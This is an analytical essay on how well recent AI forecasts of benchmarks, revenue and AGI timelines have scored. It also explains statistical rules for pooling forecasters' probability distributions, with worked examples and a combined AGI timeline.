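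An outsider can sometimes predict a revision because they know something the forecasters didn't. The latest AI Impacts respondents, for example, answered before the fast progress of 2026. It's reasonable to expect researchers to give an earlier date in the next round, but an earlier date wouldn't mean that they made poor use of what they knew in 2024.

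## How recent AI forecasts have scored

Resolved questions are better evidence than revised timelines of whether forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The questions resolved so far cover test scores, revenue and other things that anyone could check within a few years, and none is about AGI itself.

### AI came early and climate technology came late

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters debated for four months, had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 to resolve. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, and both groups gave each actual result less than a 50% chance:

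| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One result that a forecaster thought 10% likely is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, but four such results are stronger evidence. If the four questions were independent, and each percentage is the chance of a result at least that good, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The experts' forecasts imply about 1 in 500.

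The questions weren't independent, though, because one burst of progress in language models could settle all of them. At the other extreme, if the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest number in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters probably misjudged the pace of AI under either assumption. The experts may have too, but bad luck is a more plausible explanation in their case.

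Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters again underestimated the pace of progress, and the results on MATH fell far into the tail of their forecast distributions. The experiment adds less support to the tournament's findings than an independent test would, because both asked about MATH over some of the same years.

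The tournament's forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. They underestimated the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

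### LEAP's early misses

LEAP began in 2025, so most of its questions are still open. The few that reality has already settled, or nearly settled, were again mostly too slow:

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May |
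| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The last two rows come from Todd, who sits on the panel. The first is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

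A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before. The forecast was still too low, since the question asks for the best score and even 15% would beat the predicted 14%. But five solved problems are too few to show that progress was five years ahead of schedule.

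Progress in mathematics was a much bigger surprise. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An OpenAI model seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not formally validated the proof and may take years to do so. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

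### The people who got 2025 roughly right

Not everyone was too slow. The survey of 421 people mentioned earlier, which the newsletter AI Digest ran around the end of 2024, came closer. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, compared with 2042 in the AI Impacts survey from about the same time. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

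| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
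| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which is a forecast about the companies' behaviour as much as about AI.

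Respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory, overestimating some and underestimating others. They expected public concern about technology to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about 0.2. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, OpenAI's from August 2024. The correct figure, for the three companies at the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8 times, so even tripling the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would still have been too low.

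Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. Across the seven questions in the table, 77% of the 906 usable ranges contained the result, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is close to the ideal 80%, but it tests calibration on only seven outcomes. If everyone had given the same range for a question, all or none of the ranges would have contained the result.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% on the benchmark, when the previous best had been 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Those who forecast after the announcement overcorrected, and the overall median probably benefited from mixing the two groups.

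### A scenario that was too fast, then too slow

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) graded the ones for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. Something that took six months instead of the predicted two would have a pace of one third.

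They concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends on how they weighted the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so they averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

The choice of pace moves the implied dates by months. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, counting from publication, AI would automate coding in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. At 84%, the dates would be spring 2027 and mid-2028.

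Some of the individual grades are also hard to interpret. The 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research from AI tools was graded as behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The scenario missed more clearly on SWE-bench Verified, where it had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best actual score was 74.5%.

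Revenue has stayed ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure for that month at around $65 billion.

The gap narrowed as data from 2026 came in. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, raised their estimate to about 75% of the scenario's pace in July, and the project's estimate in August was 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group.

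METR's estimate is rough, so AI may not be ahead of the scenario on this measure. But the forecasters overestimated progress on several things in 2025 and, if METR's estimate is right, greatly underestimated it on one of the most important in 2026. They lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them again. Correcting their forecasts in early 2026 for being too fast would probably have made them worse.

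### Ranking the forecasters

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts less so. The tournament's AI questions partly support this ranking, because the experts gave every result a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public scored far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

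Todd's comparison is less systematic than the tournament's. He chose which forecasts to include and graded his own alongside everyone else's. Some of his were loose statements in an article, and he describes his formal ones on the LEAP panel as rushed. He does report his own large errors. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Three of his five formal forecasts were inside his stated ranges, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

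The timing of his comparison is a bigger problem than his choice of items. In October 2026, AI may already have passed a forecast for the end of the year, which shows the forecast was too low, but no such forecast can be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd admits that his own median of $225 billion for AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may be too optimistic, for example, but nobody can count it as a miss before January. A tally made partway through the year therefore has too high a share of underestimates, as does the LEAP table above. The tournament's Olympiad question, which asked for a year, has the same flaw, because only an early gold medal could have settled it by now.

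Todd suggests that things company leaders said would happen in six months have tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Applying that multiplier to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But a rule based on six-month predictions may not hold over several years, and a leader who is slightly optimistic about the next product could be very wrong about AGI in either direction.

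### Why averaging did not fix it

In the tournament, the median of the group's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual forecaster by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median also beat a rule that predicted no change, but it didn't beat one that continued the current trend.

On the AI questions, averaging could do little because most of the errors had the same direction.

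The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The rules' success doesn't show that forecasters should just have extrapolated, or that they would have predicted the Olympiad gold medal by doing so.

A forecaster also has to decide which trend to extrapolate. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd didn't know if the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued, and those forecasts turned out too slow.

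A forecasting platform can be well calibrated overall and still consistently underestimate the speed of AI progress. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some consequential areas.

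### Accurate forecasters did not share a timeline

In the 2025 survey, people with short and long timelines were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, so these results don't justify giving more weight to the AGI dates of people with short timelines. On the benchmark questions, the short-timeline group's average score was −0.014, and the long-timeline group's was slightly better at +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so this difference is tiny, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.39).

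The tournament's organisers also tested whether accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with beliefs about long-run risks, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, because two people can expect AGI in the same year and disagree about whether it will be dangerous. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the test may have missed a link between accuracy on AI questions and views about AI.

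Track records can still identify good forecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite a US government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and found people who reliably beat the baselines. They say nobody has yet worked out how to do this for long-range questions. The more recent tournament's next batch of questions, including the one on whether AGI exists, resolves in 2030. Its organisers can then check whether forecasters who were right after three years were also right after eight.

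### Should the dates move earlier?

The argument for moving AGI dates earlier is that forecasters should correct for errors that keep falling in the same direction. Several groups have underestimated AI capabilities, some of them repeatedly, and the underestimates include revenue as well as test scores.

How far to move an AGI forecast depends on what the forecasters got wrong. LEAP's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and expects AGI by 2050 if it comes this century. Counting from 2026, the first milestone is four years away and AGI comes 20 years after that. If AI is improving at software tasks twice as fast as the experts assumed, it reaches the first milestone in 2028. The AGI date then moves to 2048 if the remaining 20 years don't change, or to 2038 if everything after the first milestone also goes twice as fast.

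The benchmark record supports the two-year correction much better than the 12-year one. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve at things that AI companies can measure and train for. The experts presumably add the 20 years after 2030 because they expect other obstacles, and nobody has scored those expectations yet.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters, who had been further off than the experts in the tournament, raised their average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 levels on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20. An outsider who now shifts the forecasters' dates because of the old misses could be counting the same evidence twice. People also easily overshoot after a surprise, and the reaction to o3 is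 a small example.

Applying the same correction to every forecaster would also be a mistake. It would raise the AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts, which were about right, and would have made *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 less accurate. Even within one tournament, forecasters can err in different directions, as the forecasts about climate technology show.

### Benchmarks can saturate first

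A more basic objection to moving the dates is that a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved while AI remains far from doing most jobs. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Since a score can't pass 100%, it is easier to see this with odds. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. After five doublings of the odds, the score is

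$$\frac{32}{32 + 49} \approx 40\%$$

and after five more it is 95%. FrontierMath did something like this, going from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. A forecaster who is wrong by five doublings could therefore miss by more than 50 percentage points. Another five doublings would only take the score from 95% to 99.8%, so by then the benchmark would have almost stopped measuring progress, however much remained to be done.

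Results on RE-Bench show that passing a benchmark is different from doing the job. By the end of 2025, the best AI score was above the human experts' baseline, although the result covered only five of the seven problems. The problems are designed to resemble AI research, but AI companies still needed their researchers. Epoch AI explains that the problems are unusually clean, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. As of October 2026, there had been no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected.

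The objection was stronger at the end of 2025 than it is now. Revenue, which doesn't come from benchmark scores, has beaten almost every forecast. If the recent proofs hold up, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas was smaller than Todd expected. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is also about real research. But this evidence is still concentrated in software, mathematics and AI research, while AGI as LEAP defines it must outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

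Some correction towards earlier dates seems justified, mostly for forecasts that are old or are about events close to what the benchmarks measure. The AI Impacts researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly all of these results, so the case for moving their dates earlier is strongest. LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, when they could already see many of the early misses, and the record gives little reason to move their 2050 date by more than a few years.

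## Combining the forecasts into one distribution

LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures forecasters think something more capable could well exist before 2028. Anyone planning around both forecasts needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probability distributions into one. The common rules can give very different answers from the same forecasts.

### Three ways to average

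Let $F_i(t)$ be the probability that forecaster $i$ gives to the event happening by date $t$, and let $w_i$ be that forecaster's weight, with the weights adding to 1. The simplest rule, called linear pooling, averages the probabilities for each date:

$$F(t) = \sum_i w_i F_i(t)$$

If one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and another gives it 50%, the equal-weighted pool gives it 30%.

Quantile averaging fixes the probability and averages the dates. If $Q_i(p)$ is the date by which forecaster $i$ gives the event probability $p$, then

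$$Q(p) = \sum_i w_i Q_i(p)$$

Averaging people's median dates is one case of this, with $p$ set to 50%.

The logarithmic pool multiplies. Let $f_i(t)$ be forecaster $i$'s probability density, meaning how much probability they put on dates around $t$. The pooled density is

$$f(t) = c \prod_i f_i(t)^{w_i}$$

where $c$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

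$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

Probabilities of 10% and 50% are odds of 1/9 and 1. Their geometric mean is 1/3, so the pooled probability is 25%.

The logarithmic pool gives low probabilities much more influence than the linear pool does. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person checks under the first bed and another under the second. Neither sees a monster, so each almost rules out one bed and splits the rest of their probability between the other two. Linear pooling gives the third bed only about a 50% chance. Logarithmic pooling makes much better use of what the two people saw and gives it about 95%.

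The same property is a drawback if a low probability comes from a mistake. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event a 1% and a 10% chance, and a listener who has no idea which expert to trust. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. The post argues for the plain average, 5.5%, which is correct if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be.

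### How the rule can create the window

Suppose we give equal weight to two forecasters' distributions for when AGI will arrive. Forecaster A's is normal, with a median 5 years from now and a standard deviation of 2 years. Forecaster B's is normal, with a median 25 years from now and a standard deviation of 8 years.

| Rule | Median (years from now) | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 9 | 3 to 32 |
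| Averaging quantiles | 15 | 9 to 21 |
| Logarithmic pool | 6 | 3 to 10 |

Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities gives a distribution with one peak near 5 years and another near 25. Its median is 9 years, between the peaks, when neither forecaster thinks AGI is likely to arrive. A gives a 97.7% probability that AGI will have arrived by then and B gives 2.3%, which average to 50%.

Averaging quantiles merges the peaks into a single normal distribution with a median of (5 + 25) / 2 = 15 years and a standard deviation of (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 years. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that when the distributions all have the same shape, averaging quantiles preserves it, whereas averaging probabilities doesn't.

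The logarithmic pool weights each normal distribution by its precision, $1/\sigma^2$. A's precision is 1/4 and B's is 1/64, so A has 16 times as much influence, and the pooled mean is

$$\frac{5/4 + 25/64}{1/4 + 1/64} \approx 6.2 \text{ years}$$

B has almost no say because A is more confident. If A's narrow range comes from overconfidence, the rule has rewarded it.

Quantile averaging can give a high probability to a window that both forecasters consider unlikely. The clearest example is the window of 9 to 21 years. Quantile averaging gives it an 80% chance of containing AGI, but A gives it only 4% and B gives it 31%. The average of A's and B's probabilities is 17%. Someone who saw only the quantile-averaged forecast would think that AGI will probably arrive in the 2040s or a little before, although neither forecaster believes this and no evidence supports it.

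Small choices in how a rule is applied also affect the result. Taking the geometric mean of the odds separately for each deadline, instead of pooling the densities, gives a median of 9 years with an 80% range of about 6 to 11. An analyst who thinks the gap between 5 and 10 years matters more than the gap between 25 and 30 might average the logarithms of the two medians, which gives 11 years. Averaging the medians directly gives 15.

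### Which average has done better

Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that the two methods always give distributions with the same mean, and that quantile averaging always gives the narrower one. In the example, both means are 15 years. The variance after averaging probabilities is the forecasters' average variance plus the variance of their means around 15:

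$$\frac{2^2 + 8^2}{2} + 10^2 = 134$$

The standard deviation is 11.6 years, compared with 5 for the quantile average. Three quarters of the variance comes from the disagreement between A and B, which quantile averaging leaves out.

Whether to leave it out depends on how well the forecasters state their own uncertainty. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites Lichtendahl and colleagues and a later study in favour of quantile averaging. Lichtendahl and colleagues used economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, which economists forecast every year and get feedback on.

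Cooke's *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion from 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Quantile averaging gave the most precise answers of the methods he compared, but was less accurate. In 28 of the studies, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that its ranges were statistically accurate. AI forecasters get little feedback and probably understate their uncertainty, as argued earlier, so Cooke's result seems the better guide to timelines.

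### Shared and separate evidence

The right rule also depends on whether the forecasters have the same information. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) recommends taking the geometric average when all the opinions rest on the same information, and multiplying without averaging when each person's information is private.

One argument for combining forecasts with the geometric mean of their odds is that the result doesn't depend on whether new evidence is published before or after the forecasts are collected. Suppose two forecasters give AGI by 2035 chances of 10% and 50%, and METR then publishes a result that is four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. If both forecasters update on the result first, they move to 31% and 80%, which linear pooling averages to 55%. If someone averages their original forecasts to 30% and then updates that average, the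 answer is 63%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 57% either way.

When forecasters have private information, any average of their forecasts is underconfident. If several experts start from a low probability and each reaches 90% from different evidence, the combined evidence supports more than 90%. Multiplying the forecasts combines this evidence correctly, provided that the experts share only a fixed background that the formula accounts for.

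Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified only as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion, not as a way to find the truth. That seems too strong when forecasters make incompatible assumptions about the world. If either AI research speeds itself up or some unknown obstacle stops it, and each forecaster has worked out the dates for one of these cases, the overall probability is the average of their probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is.

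*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as favouring linear pooling for redundant information and logarithmic pooling for independent sources, whereas Dietrich and List recommend logarithmic pooling for shared information. The two recommendations are closer than they sound, because Dietrich and List are comparing logarithmic pooling with multiplying the forecasts, which gives a more extreme result. In both accounts, the more the forecasters' evidence overlaps, the closer the pooled forecast should stay to what people believed before they saw that evidence.

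### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, or more precisely away from the prior, to make up for the timidity of averages. If $p_0$ is the prior and $p$ is the logarithmic pool, the extremized probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + d\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

Setting $d = 1$ leaves the pool unchanged. If the $n$ forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, $d = n$ is exactly right.

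The right $d$ depends on how much of the evidence overlaps. Bara's theorem shows that an aggregator can't in general determine this from the reports alone.

In practice, extremizing helps on average. Neyman cites a 2014 study in which a factor equivalent to $d = 2$ worked well on real forecasts, whatever the number of forecasters. But the benefit depends on how much the forecasters' information differs. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää et al., 2015) finds that forecasts based on the same information need no extremizing, and that the best rule becomes gradually more extreme as the overlap falls. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) adds that the average of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot.

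The three AI Futures forecasters work closely together, and many other forecasters use the same METR data. If ten timelines carry about as much information as one or two independent ones, combining them loses little evidence that extremizing could restore.

AI timelines also lack an agreed prior, and the choice of prior can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 is 20%, and an analyst extremizes with $d = 2$. Pushing away from 50% lowers the probability to 6%. If the analyst thinks people would have said 5% without the recent evidence and pushes away from that instead, the probability rises to 54%.

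### Asking forecasters about each other

Another approach is to ask forecasters a question that reveals what information they share. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for their own best judgement and their estimate of the average judgement everyone else will give.

In a hypothetical panel of hundreds of forecasters, everyone has read the same report, which points to AGI in 2030. Each has also done private research as reliable as the report, and the private results scatter around 2040. Each forecaster weights the two sources equally, so the average forecast is 2035. This average gives the report half of the total weight, although it is only one of hundreds of equally reliable sources. The errors in the private research cancel out across the panel, so the best estimate is close to 2040.

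Nobody outside the panel knows about the report, but the second question exposes it. Each panellist knows that the others have read the report, and can only guess that their private research points to roughly the panellist's own best estimate. On average, they therefore expect the others to say a date halfway between 2030 and 2035, or 2032.5. The gap between this guess and the actual average shows which way the shared information pulls. The simplest correction, called minimal pivoting, moves the average by the same distance in the other direction:

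$$2035 + (2035 - 2032.5) = 2037.5$$

This removes half of the error. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a more aggressive correction. In this example, reaching 2040 would take a move twice as large.

Palley's thesis, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, reports three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two with real-world forecasts, and concludes that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the crowd's average. In a supplement to the 2019 paper, Palley and Soll show that minimal pivoting worked best when people estimated the bias of a nearly fair coin, and less well for coins that almost always landed on one side. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, also use people's predictions of their peers, but to decide how much weight to give each person.

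A panel such as LEAP could easily add this question, but it would work badly if panellists had already seen each other's forecasts, for example in published aggregates. Someone who has read that the last median was 2050 will predict 2050 for the others, whatever evidence they share. If that prediction matches the actual average, pivoting changes nothing.

Frongillo and colleagues extend the idea by modeling the answer as the sum of several independent pieces of information, each seen by some group of experts. Suppose everyone starts at 2040, and shared evidence moves them 4 years earlier, to 2036. Private evidence then moves Ada 3 years later, Bo 2 years earlier and Cy 5 years later. They report 2039, 2034 and 2041, which average 2038.

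Now ask Ada what Bo will say. She knows the shared evidence but nothing about his private evidence, so she says 2036. Subtracting 2036 from each report recovers the private evidence, and adding it all up gives

$$2036 + 3 - 2 + 5 = 2042$$

Here, one extra question recovers everything the experts know. Frongillo and colleagues point out that no formula using only the forecasts can guarantee a lasting improvement over the starting estimate as the number of experts grows. When the evidence overlaps in more complicated ways, one well-chosen question per expert is still enough. An aggregator limited to $d$ questions for $n$ experts can guarantee only a share $d/n$ of the possible improvement.

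This result applies to ideal experts, who know exactly how everyone's evidence is related. Some of the questions also require them to reason about what one colleague expects another to expect. Real forecasters might be able to answer "What will Lifland say?" but probably not questions with many more layers of expectation.

Other new methods need information that AI forecasting doesn't have. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) shows how to combine calibrated experts' forecasts into one that is also calibrated, but the aggregator must know how each expert's answers vary across kinds of case. A hospital could work this out for its doctors from years of records, but nobody could do so for an event that has never happened.

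### Epoch's earlier attempt

Epoch AI reviewed the timelines available in late 2022 and combined them using weights that eight of its staff chose. For the five explicit models, the staff estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. For the five judgement-based forecasts, they estimated how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on the question.

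Epoch then took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, because the models start from different assumptions and each weight can represent the chance that a model's assumptions hold. For the judgements, which already took many considerations into account, it used the geometric mean of the odds.

| Set | Largest weights | Pooled median | Pooled 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Cotra's model (50%), Davidson's (28%) | 2089 | 2032–3022 |
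| Judgements | Samotsvety forecasting group (40%), Metaculus (23%) | 2045 | 2025–2107 |

The staff disagreed a lot about the models, and their weights for Cotra's ranged from 14% to 83%. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 is about a third using the weights of one of the two people at those extremes, and about two thirds using the other's.

Epoch warned that the choice of rule for combining forecasts mattered even more than the weights, especially for the models. Averaging the models' median dates would have given 2102 at the earliest. One model with a weight of 3% had a median after the year 3000, which alone made that average at least 27 years later than if the model's median had been 2100. When Epoch averaged probabilities, that model could change the chance for any date by at most three percentage points.

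The weights reflected trustworthiness and didn't correct for shared sources, so Cotra's model entered both sets. Still, Epoch published every weight, distribution and rule, so readers can change any of them and see the effect.

### Combining the forecasts of 2026

We can combine the 2026 forecasts in a similar way if they are all about one event. LEAP's definition of AGI is the most convenient because it is precise and comes with a range. The calculation below drops the condition that AGI arrives this century and allows for deliberate slowdowns.

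Four groups gave enough information to use. LEAP's experts and superforecasters count as one group because they answered the same survey, and the three AI Futures authors count as one because they share a model and data. The other two groups are the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus forecasters. Each group has a weight of one quarter, regardless of its size.

For each group, assume that the logarithm of the time until AGI is normally distributed. If $t$ is the number of years after the end of 2026, $m$ is the median and $s$ is the spread,

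$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Group | m | s | Median (end of year) | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 30 | 0.93 | 2056 | 2036–2125 |
| AI researchers | 24 | 1.1 | 2050 | 2032–2125 |
| Metaculus | 6 | 1.0 | 2032 | 2028–2048 |
| AI Futures authors | 3 | 1.3 | 2029 | 2027–2042 |

LEAP's curve fits the panel's answers well. It gives a 41% chance by 2050 and 83% by 2100, compared with 40% and 80% in the survey.

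The researchers' curve needs more guesswork. Their two headline dates, 2042 and 2098, are 16 and 72 years away. The geometric mean of those distances is 34 years, which gives 2060. The assumed median is 2050, ten years earlier, because LEAP's event is easier than either of theirs and because they answered in 2024. The spread comes from Epoch's 80% range for their 2022 survey, 2029 to 2148.

Metaculus's median is its July forecast, rounded. This treats its definition of AGI as equivalent to LEAP's, which could be wrong in either direction.

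The AI Futures authors gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no slowdown. The midpoint is 50%. A 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut this to 10% lowers the overall probability to 38%. To meet LEAP's definition of AGI, a system must also be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that AGI exists, so the assumed curve reaches 38% a year later, at the end of 2028.

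Hassabis gave no probability, and Christiano was forecasting a different event. Including them would also give more weight to people close to the same few companies. Erdil's date of 2040 for full automation is one person's forecast and falls between the groups.

| By the end of | LEAP | AI researchers | Metaculus | AI Futures | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
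| 2028 | 0.2% | 1% | 14% | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| 2030 | 2% | 5% | 34% | 59% | 25% | 14% |
| 2035 | 10% | 19% | 66% | 80% | 44% | 40% |
| 2040 | 21% | 31% | 80% | 88% | 55% | 58% |
| 2050 | 41% | 50% | 92% | 95% | 69% | 77% |
| 2060 | 55% | 62% | 96% | 97% | 78% | 86% |
| 2100 | 83% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 92% | 97% |

Both rules give a median in 2038. Two groups expect AGI well before then and two expect it well after, so each combined distribution reaches 50% in the gap, as with A and B. The matching medians are therefore not a sign that 2038 is right. The rules differ on the early and late dates, with an 80% range of 2028–2092 for the average of probabilities and 2030–2068 for the geometric mean.

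Averaging the probabilities seems easier to defend here. Much of the disagreement is about whether fast progress in software will carry over to everything else, and a planner doesn't know whether it will.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on numbers that nobody reported. LEAP's 0.2% for 2028 comes from the assumed shape of the curve, because the panel's earliest quartile was 2039. Changing the 0.2% to 2% would raise the geometric mean for 2028 from 3.7% to 6.5%, but the average by less than half a percentage point.

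### Leaving out one group at a time

Dropping each group in turn shows how much the result depends on it.

| Group left out | Median, average of probabilities | Median, geometric mean | By 2030, average of probabilities | By 2030, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2038 | 2038 | 25% | 14% |
| LEAP | 2034 | 2034 | 33% | 26% |
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2036 | 32% | 18% |
| Metaculus | 2042 | 2041 | 22% | 10% |
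| AI Futures authors | 2044 | 2043 | 14% | 7% |

The median stays between 2034 and 2044, but the chance of AGI by 2030 varies much more, from 7% to 33%, depending on the combining rule and the groups. That is a large difference for someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI this decade.

The uncertainty about the AI researchers' median date has only a small effect on the pooled median. Averaging the probabilities gives a pooled median of 2037 if the researchers' median is set to 2042, and 2041 if it is set to 2098. The 56-year difference shifts the result by only four years because the group has a quarter of the weight and the linear pool limits how far one late forecast can move the median.

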